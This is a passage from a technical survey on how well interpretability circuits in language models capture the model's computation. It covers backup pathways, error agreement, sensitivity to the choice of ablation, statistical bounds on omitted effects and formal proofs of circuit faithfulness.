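Each head outputs 1 when it is active and 0 when ablated, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. B then takes these values:

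| Gate | Both active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads active and removes one. In the AND gate, removing either head changes B from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. In the OR gate, removing either head alone leaves B at 1, so noising one head at a time finds neither. Denoising starts with neither head active and restores one. This has no effect in the AND gate, but it changes B from 0 to 1 in the OR gate, so denoising finds both heads there. Both methods find both heads in the ADDER gate, because each head contributes separately to the sum.

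Most automated searches for circuits use noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes one such search, ACDC, which starts at the output and works backward, testing the edges into each component. If cutting an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

At an OR gate, ACDC might first cut the edge from A₁. The output stays the same, so the edge remains cut. Cutting the edge from A₂ then changes B to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly but omits A₁, which was just as active as A₂ and could have produced the output alone. Testing the edges in the opposite order would have kept A₁ and dropped A₂.

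Some faster methods estimate the effect of each edge while all the others stay intact. Both edges into an OR gate then appear to have almost no effect, so the search can drop both and leave the circuit unfaithful.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces such failures to the theory of causation behind these tests. On a simple counterfactual theory, an event causes an effect only if the effect would not have happened without it. When two events occur and each is sufficient for the effect, removing just one would not prevent it, so neither counts as a cause.

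Mueller adds that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive, as a toy model of self-repair from McGrath and colleagues shows. A component x outputs 1, and a backup f outputs 0 while x works but 1 if x fails. The final output is x + f. Ablating x changes f from 0 to 1, and making that change to f alone raises the output from 1 to 2. But ablating x leaves the output at 1, because the increase in f offsets the loss of x. A researcher who tested the links from x to f and from f to the output separately could wrongly conclude that ablating x changes the output.

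### Searching in both directions

To recover the missing routes, Chen and colleagues ran each search with both noising and denoising. They classified edges found only with noising as AND edges, those found only with denoising as OR edges, and those found with both as ADDER edges. To build a more complete circuit, they combined the noising and denoising effects when deciding which edges to keep.

The tests used GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks: IOI, completing a date range with a later year, and grammatical agreement. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. At equal sizes, removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only circuits when found with ACDC or with a method that trains a mask over the edges, and more faithful when found with the method that estimates each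 edge separately.

Combined circuits also varied less between runs, as expected if noising keeps an arbitrary route from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, the combined method reduced the average difference by 127 edges with ACDC and by about 510 with the trained mask. In the IOI circuit, OR edges usually came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

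The gate labels are less certain because Chen and colleagues assume that the noising and denoising circuits should have equal numbers of edges. If the noising circuit were much larger, many ADDER edges would get the label AND. Each gate type's share also depended on the search method, so these results don't show how common OR gates are in GPT-2.

Denoising also has a weakness because it can miss a backup that is completely inactive on clean inputs and turns on only when the main route fails. It can find parallel routes that form an OR gate because both are active in the clean run, so copying either one's clean value into the corrupted run restores the output. But an inactive backup's clean value contains no useful signal, so copying it restores nothing.

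### Finding inactive backups

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same effect when ablated and the same gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes. No score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set S of main components that the researcher supplies. Each other component u gets the score

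effect of ablating u after S is gone − effect of ablating u while S is present,

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. In the OR gate above, if S contains A₁, ablating A₂ changes B by 1 after A₁ is gone and by 0 while A₁ is present, so A₂ scores 1 if one measures the effect by the change in B. An irrelevant component scores 0. So does a component whose effect is equally large in both conditions.

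Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as S and checked whether the method ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they set S to other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method was therefore detecting a response to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

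They then added the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. Removing the name movers changed the circuit and the model by different amounts, and the added heads reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen by another selection method reduced it further, to 0.18, but ablating them affected the model quite differently from ablating the known backups. A low incompleteness score for one set of removed heads, K, therefore doesn't show that the added components are the right ones.

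Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much repair each head did after an ablation. The rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of 12 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method also needs a main set to start from, so it cannot by itself find the backups of an unidentified circuit.

### Ablation completeness

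A cheaper test is ablation completeness, the share of performance that remains without the circuit. Marks and colleagues used this measure for their feature circuits, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give it alongside the matching formula for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

ablation completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅)).

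Here m is performance on the task, M∖C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ means that every component under study is ablated.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit alone has 3.8, and the model without the circuit has 2.4. If ablating everything gives 0, faithfulness is 0.95 and ablation completeness is 0.60. The circuit alone produces nearly all of the logit difference, but the rest of the model can produce 60% of it without the circuit. Faithfulness doesn't measure this, because computing it never involves running the rest of the model by itself.

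If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the gap between the circuit and the model, which faithfulness measures. If K is the whole circuit, the score is the size of the numerator of ablation completeness. Neither measure tests what happens when K contains only part of the circuit, and some backups appear only then.

The backup name movers are a likely example. Chen and colleagues found that these heads receive input from several S-inhibition heads. Suppose a circuit includes the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but omits the backups. Ablating the whole circuit also removes that input to the backups, so performance would probably collapse and the circuit would get a good score. Ablating only the name movers would leave that input intact and reveal that the circuit is missing the backups.

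A circuit can also get a perfect ablation completeness score while explaining very little. If a task needs two components to work together, ablating either one stops the model from doing the task. A circuit containing just one of them therefore gets a perfect score of 0. But its faithfulness is poor because it cannot do the task alone, so researchers need to report both scores.

Arora and colleagues did so for a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which is impressively few for a model of that size. But the circuit includes only MLP neurons, so its scores provide little evidence about what the attention heads contribute. They also don't rule out backups that would appear only if a researcher ablated only some of the 200 neurons.

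### Removing a component to make a circuit complete

In an online post, Niels and Iván constructed examples in which the incompleteness score does not match the everyday idea that making something complete means adding what is missing. In one example, component A can do the task by itself. The model also has a component that always outputs +1 and another that always outputs −1, and its final output is the sum of all three. Ablation sets a component's output to zero.

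The full model works because the +1 and −1 cancel, and A alone works too. But a circuit made of A and the +1 component gives the wrong sum. Its incompleteness score is high even when K is empty, because the definition counts every unfaithful circuit as incomplete. Removing the +1 component leaves only A, which is complete. Adding the −1 component would also work, and a researcher can't tell from the score which to do.

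This example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace the missing component's output with its average, −1, and the circuit would work. But mean ablation has the same problem if the two outputs vary across inputs and always cancel, because replacing one with its average leaves the variation in the other uncancelled.

Something similar may happen in real circuits. The full IOI circuit includes many heads that affect the model's answer but are missing from the simpler circuit, yet the full circuit's logit difference was further from the model's than the simpler circuit's was. Adding a component can make a circuit less faithful if the circuit still lacks whatever normally offsets that component.

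### Whether an inactive backup belongs in the explanation

The incompleteness score requires a circuit to include every backup. Niels and Iván call this a debatable design decision. McGrath and colleagues likewise ask whether the component that acts in the intact network is responsible for an output, or whether the components that compensate after an ablation are. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern what caused a particular outcome, may help.

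The case for leaving an inactive backup out of an explanation is that it contributes nothing to the present output. Its behaviour after an ablation is a fact about an altered network, and McGrath and colleagues point out that such ablations never occur in normal use. Including every backup would also make explanations longer and harder to understand.

Explanations that include backup pathways help people predict what would happen if something changed. GPT-2 would usually still output "Mary" without its name movers, but many readers will infer the opposite if a researcher says that it outputs "Mary" because the name movers copy that name. An engineer who tried to remove a dangerous capability by deleting its main circuit could likewise wrongly assume that the capability was gone. Gong and colleagues therefore argue that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model should include how other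 components take over when the main ones fail.

An explanation's purpose determines whether it should include backup components. An explanation of how a network produced its answers on a given set of inputs can leave out a component that was inactive on all of them, but a claim that the network lacks a capability, or will lose it after an edit, has to account for backups. A high incompleteness score can therefore refute a claim about the edited network without showing that the explanation of the original answers was wrong.

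This argument justifies only some omissions. Both routes through an OR gate are active on ordinary inputs, so even an account limited to those inputs should include both. The backup name movers in GPT-2 are also partly active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57, about a fifth of the correct name's lead. A backup that is inactive on every test input may still become active in ordinary use if some other input makes the main components fail.

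## Computation that matters only for errors and rare inputs

Backup pathways mainly affect the output after another component fails. Other computation that the abstraction omits runs in the intact network on ordinary inputs but changes the answer on only a few of them, so it barely affects an average score. For example, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of Mary-and-John (IOI) sentences. A "circuit" that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model more than 99% of the time but explain none of its mistakes.

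### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured agreement separately on the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They gave each prompt a list of candidate answers (two names for IOI) and took the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of its wrong answers that the circuit also gives, so here a correct answer from the circuit counts as disagreement.

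On IOI, GPT-2 small made 884 errors in 100,000 test sentences. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used six settings from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public test suite. These covered subtraction and easy and hard science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The researchers left out tasks on which the models made almost no errors, such as addition.

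For IOI and docstring, they tried mean ablation, resample ablation and optimal ablation, which replaces each omitted component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output close to the model's. They tested the manual IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG, which ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate, and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over them. The IOI results, in per cent, were:

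| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resample ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, the manual circuit recovered 96% of the model's average logit difference, which most researchers would consider excellent, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because IOI has two candidate names, the circuit gave the right name in all the other cases, and it is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Choosing a name at random would have reproduced about half of the errors.

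Optimal ablation didn't help much, with error agreement between 8.1% and 44.0%. A search that rewarded correct answers can't explain the low agreement, because all three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

### Rarity and close calls

The rarity of errors may not fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. Gemma got 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions used for discovery wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a follow-up on IOI, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

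Confidence explains more of the gap on some tasks. A model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer on which the model's top candidate had a similar lead over the runner-up. On ARC-Challenge, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers overall but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of errors, so it handles close calls poorly whether the model is right or wrong. Gemma's circuits on ARC-Easy still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several sizes after matching. On IOI, matching made little difference to the manual circuit under mean ablation, which still reproduced 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of errors.

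A small gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors doesn't always mean the circuit reproduces the errors well. Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap for the manual docstring circuit from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Under mean ablation, another docstring circuit, found with EAP-IG, reproduced more of the model's wrong answers (69.4%) than its right ones (65.6%).

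### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the manual IOI circuit to find out what it was missing. Each addition was one attention head at one kind of token position. They used gradients to shortlist candidates and then ran the enlarged circuits. A circuit scored higher for reproducing the model's errors and lower for having extra parts or for any drop in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

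The search produced 63 additions to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 sentences the model got wrong, and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the rest. The circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

A larger circuit might reproduce more errors just because it is larger, so the team also built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. A second control added a constant to the score of the repeated name, a crude way of producing wrong answers. When it matched the real extension's agreement with the model on correct answers, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Some other remedies did not beat controls of this kind. Replacing omitted activity with values from sentences the model got wrong also raised error agreement,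 but a constant shift did at least as well.

The repair works, but it expands the circuit from 26 parts to 89 to cover fewer than 1% of sentences. On a further 5,200 prompts, the circuit also lost 0.85 points of correct agreement, more than the search was meant to allow.

One of the traced errors occurs on a prompt in which Sara and Courtney go to a hospital, followed by "Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 predicts "Courtney", whereas the manual circuit predicts "Sara". In the published account, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the object being given plays no part. The restored heads pass information about that object to the S-inhibition heads, which changes the signal the S-inhibition heads send. As a result, the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

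When Zhang and colleagues inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal into the manual circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They then replaced what the restored heads read at the object's position with what those heads would read if the object were a snack, which brought back the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the S-inhibition outputs fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads. Nobody knows which property of a bone causes the errors.

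Zhang and colleagues consider error agreement a necessary but insufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit can produce the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason. In their results on ARC-Challenge, for example, adding a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter raised a Qwen circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% without adding any of the model's components. The test also can't be used on a model that makes no errors on the task, though such a model may still get some of its right answers using computation that the circuit omits.

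### Averaging during discovery

Averaging over examples can exclude a rare mechanism from a circuit before anyone tests the circuit. Many discovery methods estimate each edge's effect on every example, average the estimates and keep the edges with the highest averages. An edge with an effect of 1 on 1% of examples and no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.01. It ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.05 on every example, even if it determines the answer on that 1%.

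Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a task has a single mechanism. They made variants of four tasks, for instance by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence, and found a circuit for each variant. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each remained faithful on the other variant. One task, given to Qwen2.5-7B, was to identify which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

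*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on which name came first. Because the study didn't trace circuits for wrong answers, it can't show whether those form clusters of their own.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) likewise found that differently worded prompts activate different circuits. They doubt that researchers can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because nobody can list every way of phrasing it.

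Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits looked different but largely worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than low edge overlap is.

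### Worst cases on single inputs

A more direct remedy for averages is to look for the input on which circuit and model differ most. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for IOI, docstring and the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. They ran each circuit on a million pairs of inputs, using one input of each pair for resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of model and circuit. With the pairs matched as in the original datasets, they found:

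| Task | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI inputs look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with nearly 700 times the probability of its next choice. The greater-than circuit performed well, and its most likely answers were all valid even on its ten worst inputs.

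The IOI circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. They didn't trace any such component, and their dataset contained only eight objects. The bone case makes the general idea more credible, because Zhang and colleagues did trace an omitted influence of the object there. However, the model gets the necklace sentence right and the circuit gets it wrong, which is the reverse of the bone case.

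Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single inputs are "largely benign". Their target is a measure that divides by the size of the model's own behaviour:

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's change ÷ model's change|,

where the change is how far the output moves between a corrupted and a clean input. If the model's output moves by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.76, unfaithfulness is 0.05. If they move by 0.01 and 0.05, the circuit is off by the same 0.04, but unfaithfulness is 4. This is a fair objection to ratios. It doesn't dispose of the necklace example, because KL divergence involves no such division and the circuit confidently names the wrong person.

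The largest divergence between circuit and model in a sample of inputs may be well below the true maximum. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids sampling by requiring a proof that the two agree within a set tolerance at every point of a continuous region around chosen inputs. The proof assumes one fixed replacement value for everything outside the circuit, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the region.

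### Scores that change with the ablation

All these tests replace the omitted computation with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. It then retested the IOI circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%.

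Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the circuit's median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the scores.

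The order of the arithmetic also affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The published figure comes from the first method, where the circuit's excess on one prompt can cancel its shortfall on another. Miller and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

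They argue that no single ablation is correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. In one of their examples, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one edge carries only token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation preserves this information and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge appears essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions.

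Newer work has the same problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports docstring circuits found and tested with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuits for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B had zero accuracy, while one for Llama 3.2 1B kept 92%. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, rather than only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the unselected edges also contributed.

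### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could tolerate unstable scores if the better circuit still scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team that introduced error agreement, tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of equally large circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On separate prompts, they measured its behaviour, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the behavioural measure.

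They ran four discovery methods many times on four language-model tasks. Even with resample ablation on both sides of the comparison, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Across all methods, the rate was 18.0% with resample ablation, 27.6% when the faithfulness score used mean ablation, and 41.2% when it used zero ablation.

Most of the losses under resample ablation were small, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Each set had only 100 prompts, so a single prompt could account for a one-point difference, and some of these reversals are probably noise. KL divergence and agreement on the top answer also measure different things, but neither this nor noise explains the worst cases. When Geng and colleagues scored artificial variants of the greater-than circuit with zero ablation, 53.4% of pairs were misranked, and the circuit ranked higher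 in those pairs behaved about 25 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit, so they run under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacement values. To test this, they picked 100 misrankings that appeared on both sets of prompts, left the circuits unchanged, and restored some of the omitted signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 cases, some choice of restored signals corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

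The search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which made success more likely, but each restoration also had to work on prompts not used to choose it. Geng and colleagues warn that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself. They also measured behaviour under resample ablation, so their standard for the better circuit depends on an ablation too. Isolating a circuit without disturbing the components inside it remains an open problem.

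## Bounding the remainder, or building descriptions without one

Ablating what an explanation omits gives a score only for the chosen ablation method and inputs. Anyone relying on the explanation would prefer an upper limit on how much the omitted computation could matter. Statistical methods can give such a limit for inputs drawn at random, and a proof can give one for every input in a defined set. Some researchers instead describe the network as parts that add up exactly to the whole, which leaves no reconstruction error to bound.

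### Patching everything that looked unimportant

Researchers can test directly whether a component matters by replacing its value with the one it takes on another prompt and seeing how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, which is impractical for large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each token position separately. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

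Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that these estimates can miss important components. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it is misleading when a head's attention is already close to its maximum and only a large change would move it. The estimate can also fail when a component raises the answer's score by one route and lowers it by another, because a small error in either part can make the total look like zero.

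After correcting for both problems, they devised a check for anything the estimates still missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates and drew random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability p. They patched each subset as a whole and recorded the change in the output. The estimated effect of component n is

average change when the subset contains n − average change when it doesn't.

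If effects roughly add up, the other components contribute equally to both averages and cancel, so every run provides information about every component. A t-test for each component then shows whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or larger. The smallest θ ruled out for all components is an upper bound on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level.

Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. In one test, the method needed fairly few samples to find the largest effect that the estimates had missed. In another, the estimates had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling with more samples.

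The bound covers one component at a time. If 10,000 omitted components each have an effect of at most 0.001, all in the same direction, together they could shift the output by as much as 10. The bound is also on average effects, so a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can look harmless.

Parallel pathways are a further problem because their effects aren't additive. If two omitted components form an OR gate, a random subset that contains the first also contains the second with probability p, so the estimated effect of the first is only p times the effect of removing both. If p is 1%, the method would need very many samples to detect the pair.

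### Testing the rest of the model together

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test all the omitted components at once. They remove the circuit and run the rest of the model, its complement, on the same task. If the circuit performs all the computation for the task, the complement's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score. They measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

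Three of the six published circuits tested passed this independence test: two that were hard-coded into small transformers, and the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. The circuits for the Mary-and-John, greater-than and docstring tasks failed, so the rest of the model still carries information about each task. These failures are good evidence of a remainder, and the test doesn't require guessing which components are missing.

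Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis is independence, so a small dataset makes the test easier to pass. The test also checks only whether the scores vary together. A complement that favoured the right answer by the same 2.4 logits on every example would pass, even though ablation completeness would show how much performance remains without the circuit.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and which property of the input each part depends on. In the shapes puzzle, the hypothesis might be that four neurons record only whether the first pair matches. The test replaces the activity of those neurons with their activity on another input whose first pair gives the same result. Parts assumed to be irrelevant get their values from unrelated inputs. If performance falls,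 something that the hypothesis leaves out must matter.

A researcher could pass this test trivially by claiming that every part depends on every detail of the input, because the test could then replace nothing. The score is therefore informative only if we also know how much the hypothesis rules out. The score is also usually an average over sampled inputs, so it can hide the rare failures described earlier.

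### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a researcher compares an abstraction with the network on 30,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^30,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^30,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0001.

After 30,000 trials without a disagreement, the researcher can be 95% confident that the two disagree on at most about 1 input in 10,000. For n trials without a disagreement, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. One disagreement in the 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

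These limits fall slowly as the number of trials grows. A million trials without a failure give a limit of 3 in a million, and a limit of one in a billion takes 3 billion trials. A system that handles 100 million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day and still satisfy the first bound.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled. Suppose one request in 1,000 is written as computer code, as in the refusal example. A sample of 30,000 requests then contains only about 30 of these. Even if none of the 30 produces a failure, a failure rate of up to 9.5% remains plausible for such requests. The researcher could draw 30,000 more requests written as code, but only after thinking to test code. People who try to defeat a model's safeguards don't choose their inputs at random, so a low overall failure rate offers little protection against them.

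### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's average accuracy is at least some number b. A good explanation should allow a short proof with b close to the true accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation of how each one works is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to. Because there are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could also check them all and compare the proofs with the models' actual accuracy.

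| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify the network's parts further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| As above, with cruder limits on how parts combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. The second proof uses the fact that if a network of this kind is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation and need less checking, but their guarantees are weaker because the explanation isn't exactly right.

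The proof has to assume the worst possible behavior from every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 8 logits, and 20 unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.5. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by about 2, so the network is almost always right. In the worst case they subtract 10, which is more than the lead, so the proof can't guarantee that the network is right.

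A proof is a much stricter test than an ordinary ablation. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on word order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Most researchers would then drop this part from the explanation, but a proof still has to bound the harm it could do on every input.

Small errors also compound when a proof assumes the worst case. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one component of that product is about 620 times as large as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four small errors combined in the worst way, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If so,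 proofs of this kind would have to treat a lot of harmless noise as harmful. They suggest arguing about typical cases instead, which would give up the guarantee.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any other method. The grade has to include proof length, because checking every input gives the best bound without explaining anything. Gross and colleagues also count the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. This count comes closer than most scores to measuring how much an explanation leaves out. It falls from about a billion for the exhaustive proof to about 16,000 for the second proof, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones.

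A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures. The 95.3% bound allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

### Circuits with certificates

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* guarantees that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a small region around each chosen image, instead of measuring average accuracy. It places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check that they agree. The search starts from the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

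The experiments used small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and an aircraft taxiing task (TaxiNet). For comparison, the study repeated the search but checked agreement only on sampled images, then tested how many of the resulting circuits maintained that agreement across the whole region.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held up | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
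|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

By construction, all the certified circuits still match the network on inputs close to the original images. On average, they had only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits, where a component is a neuron for MNIST and an image filter for the other datasets. The sampled circuits were therefore missing little, but enough that most of them failed to match the network on inputs close to the images where they had matched it. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

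Those certificates assume that every omitted component outputs zero. A second kind allows the omitted components to take any values the network can produce in the region, which removes much of the arbitrariness in choosing an ablation. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard, while certified circuits of about the same size met it every time.

The two guarantees together also solve a problem with the incompleteness score, which can improve when a researcher removes a component. Under certain conditions on the region, adding components to a circuit that has both guarantees can never break it.

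The proof won't necessarily reveal a parallel pathway that is equally active throughout a region. Current verifiers also can't handle state-of-the-art models, though the study expresses a reasonable hope that they will improve. Another difficulty is that a region around an image has no obvious counterpart for text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning.

### Why the search itself is hard

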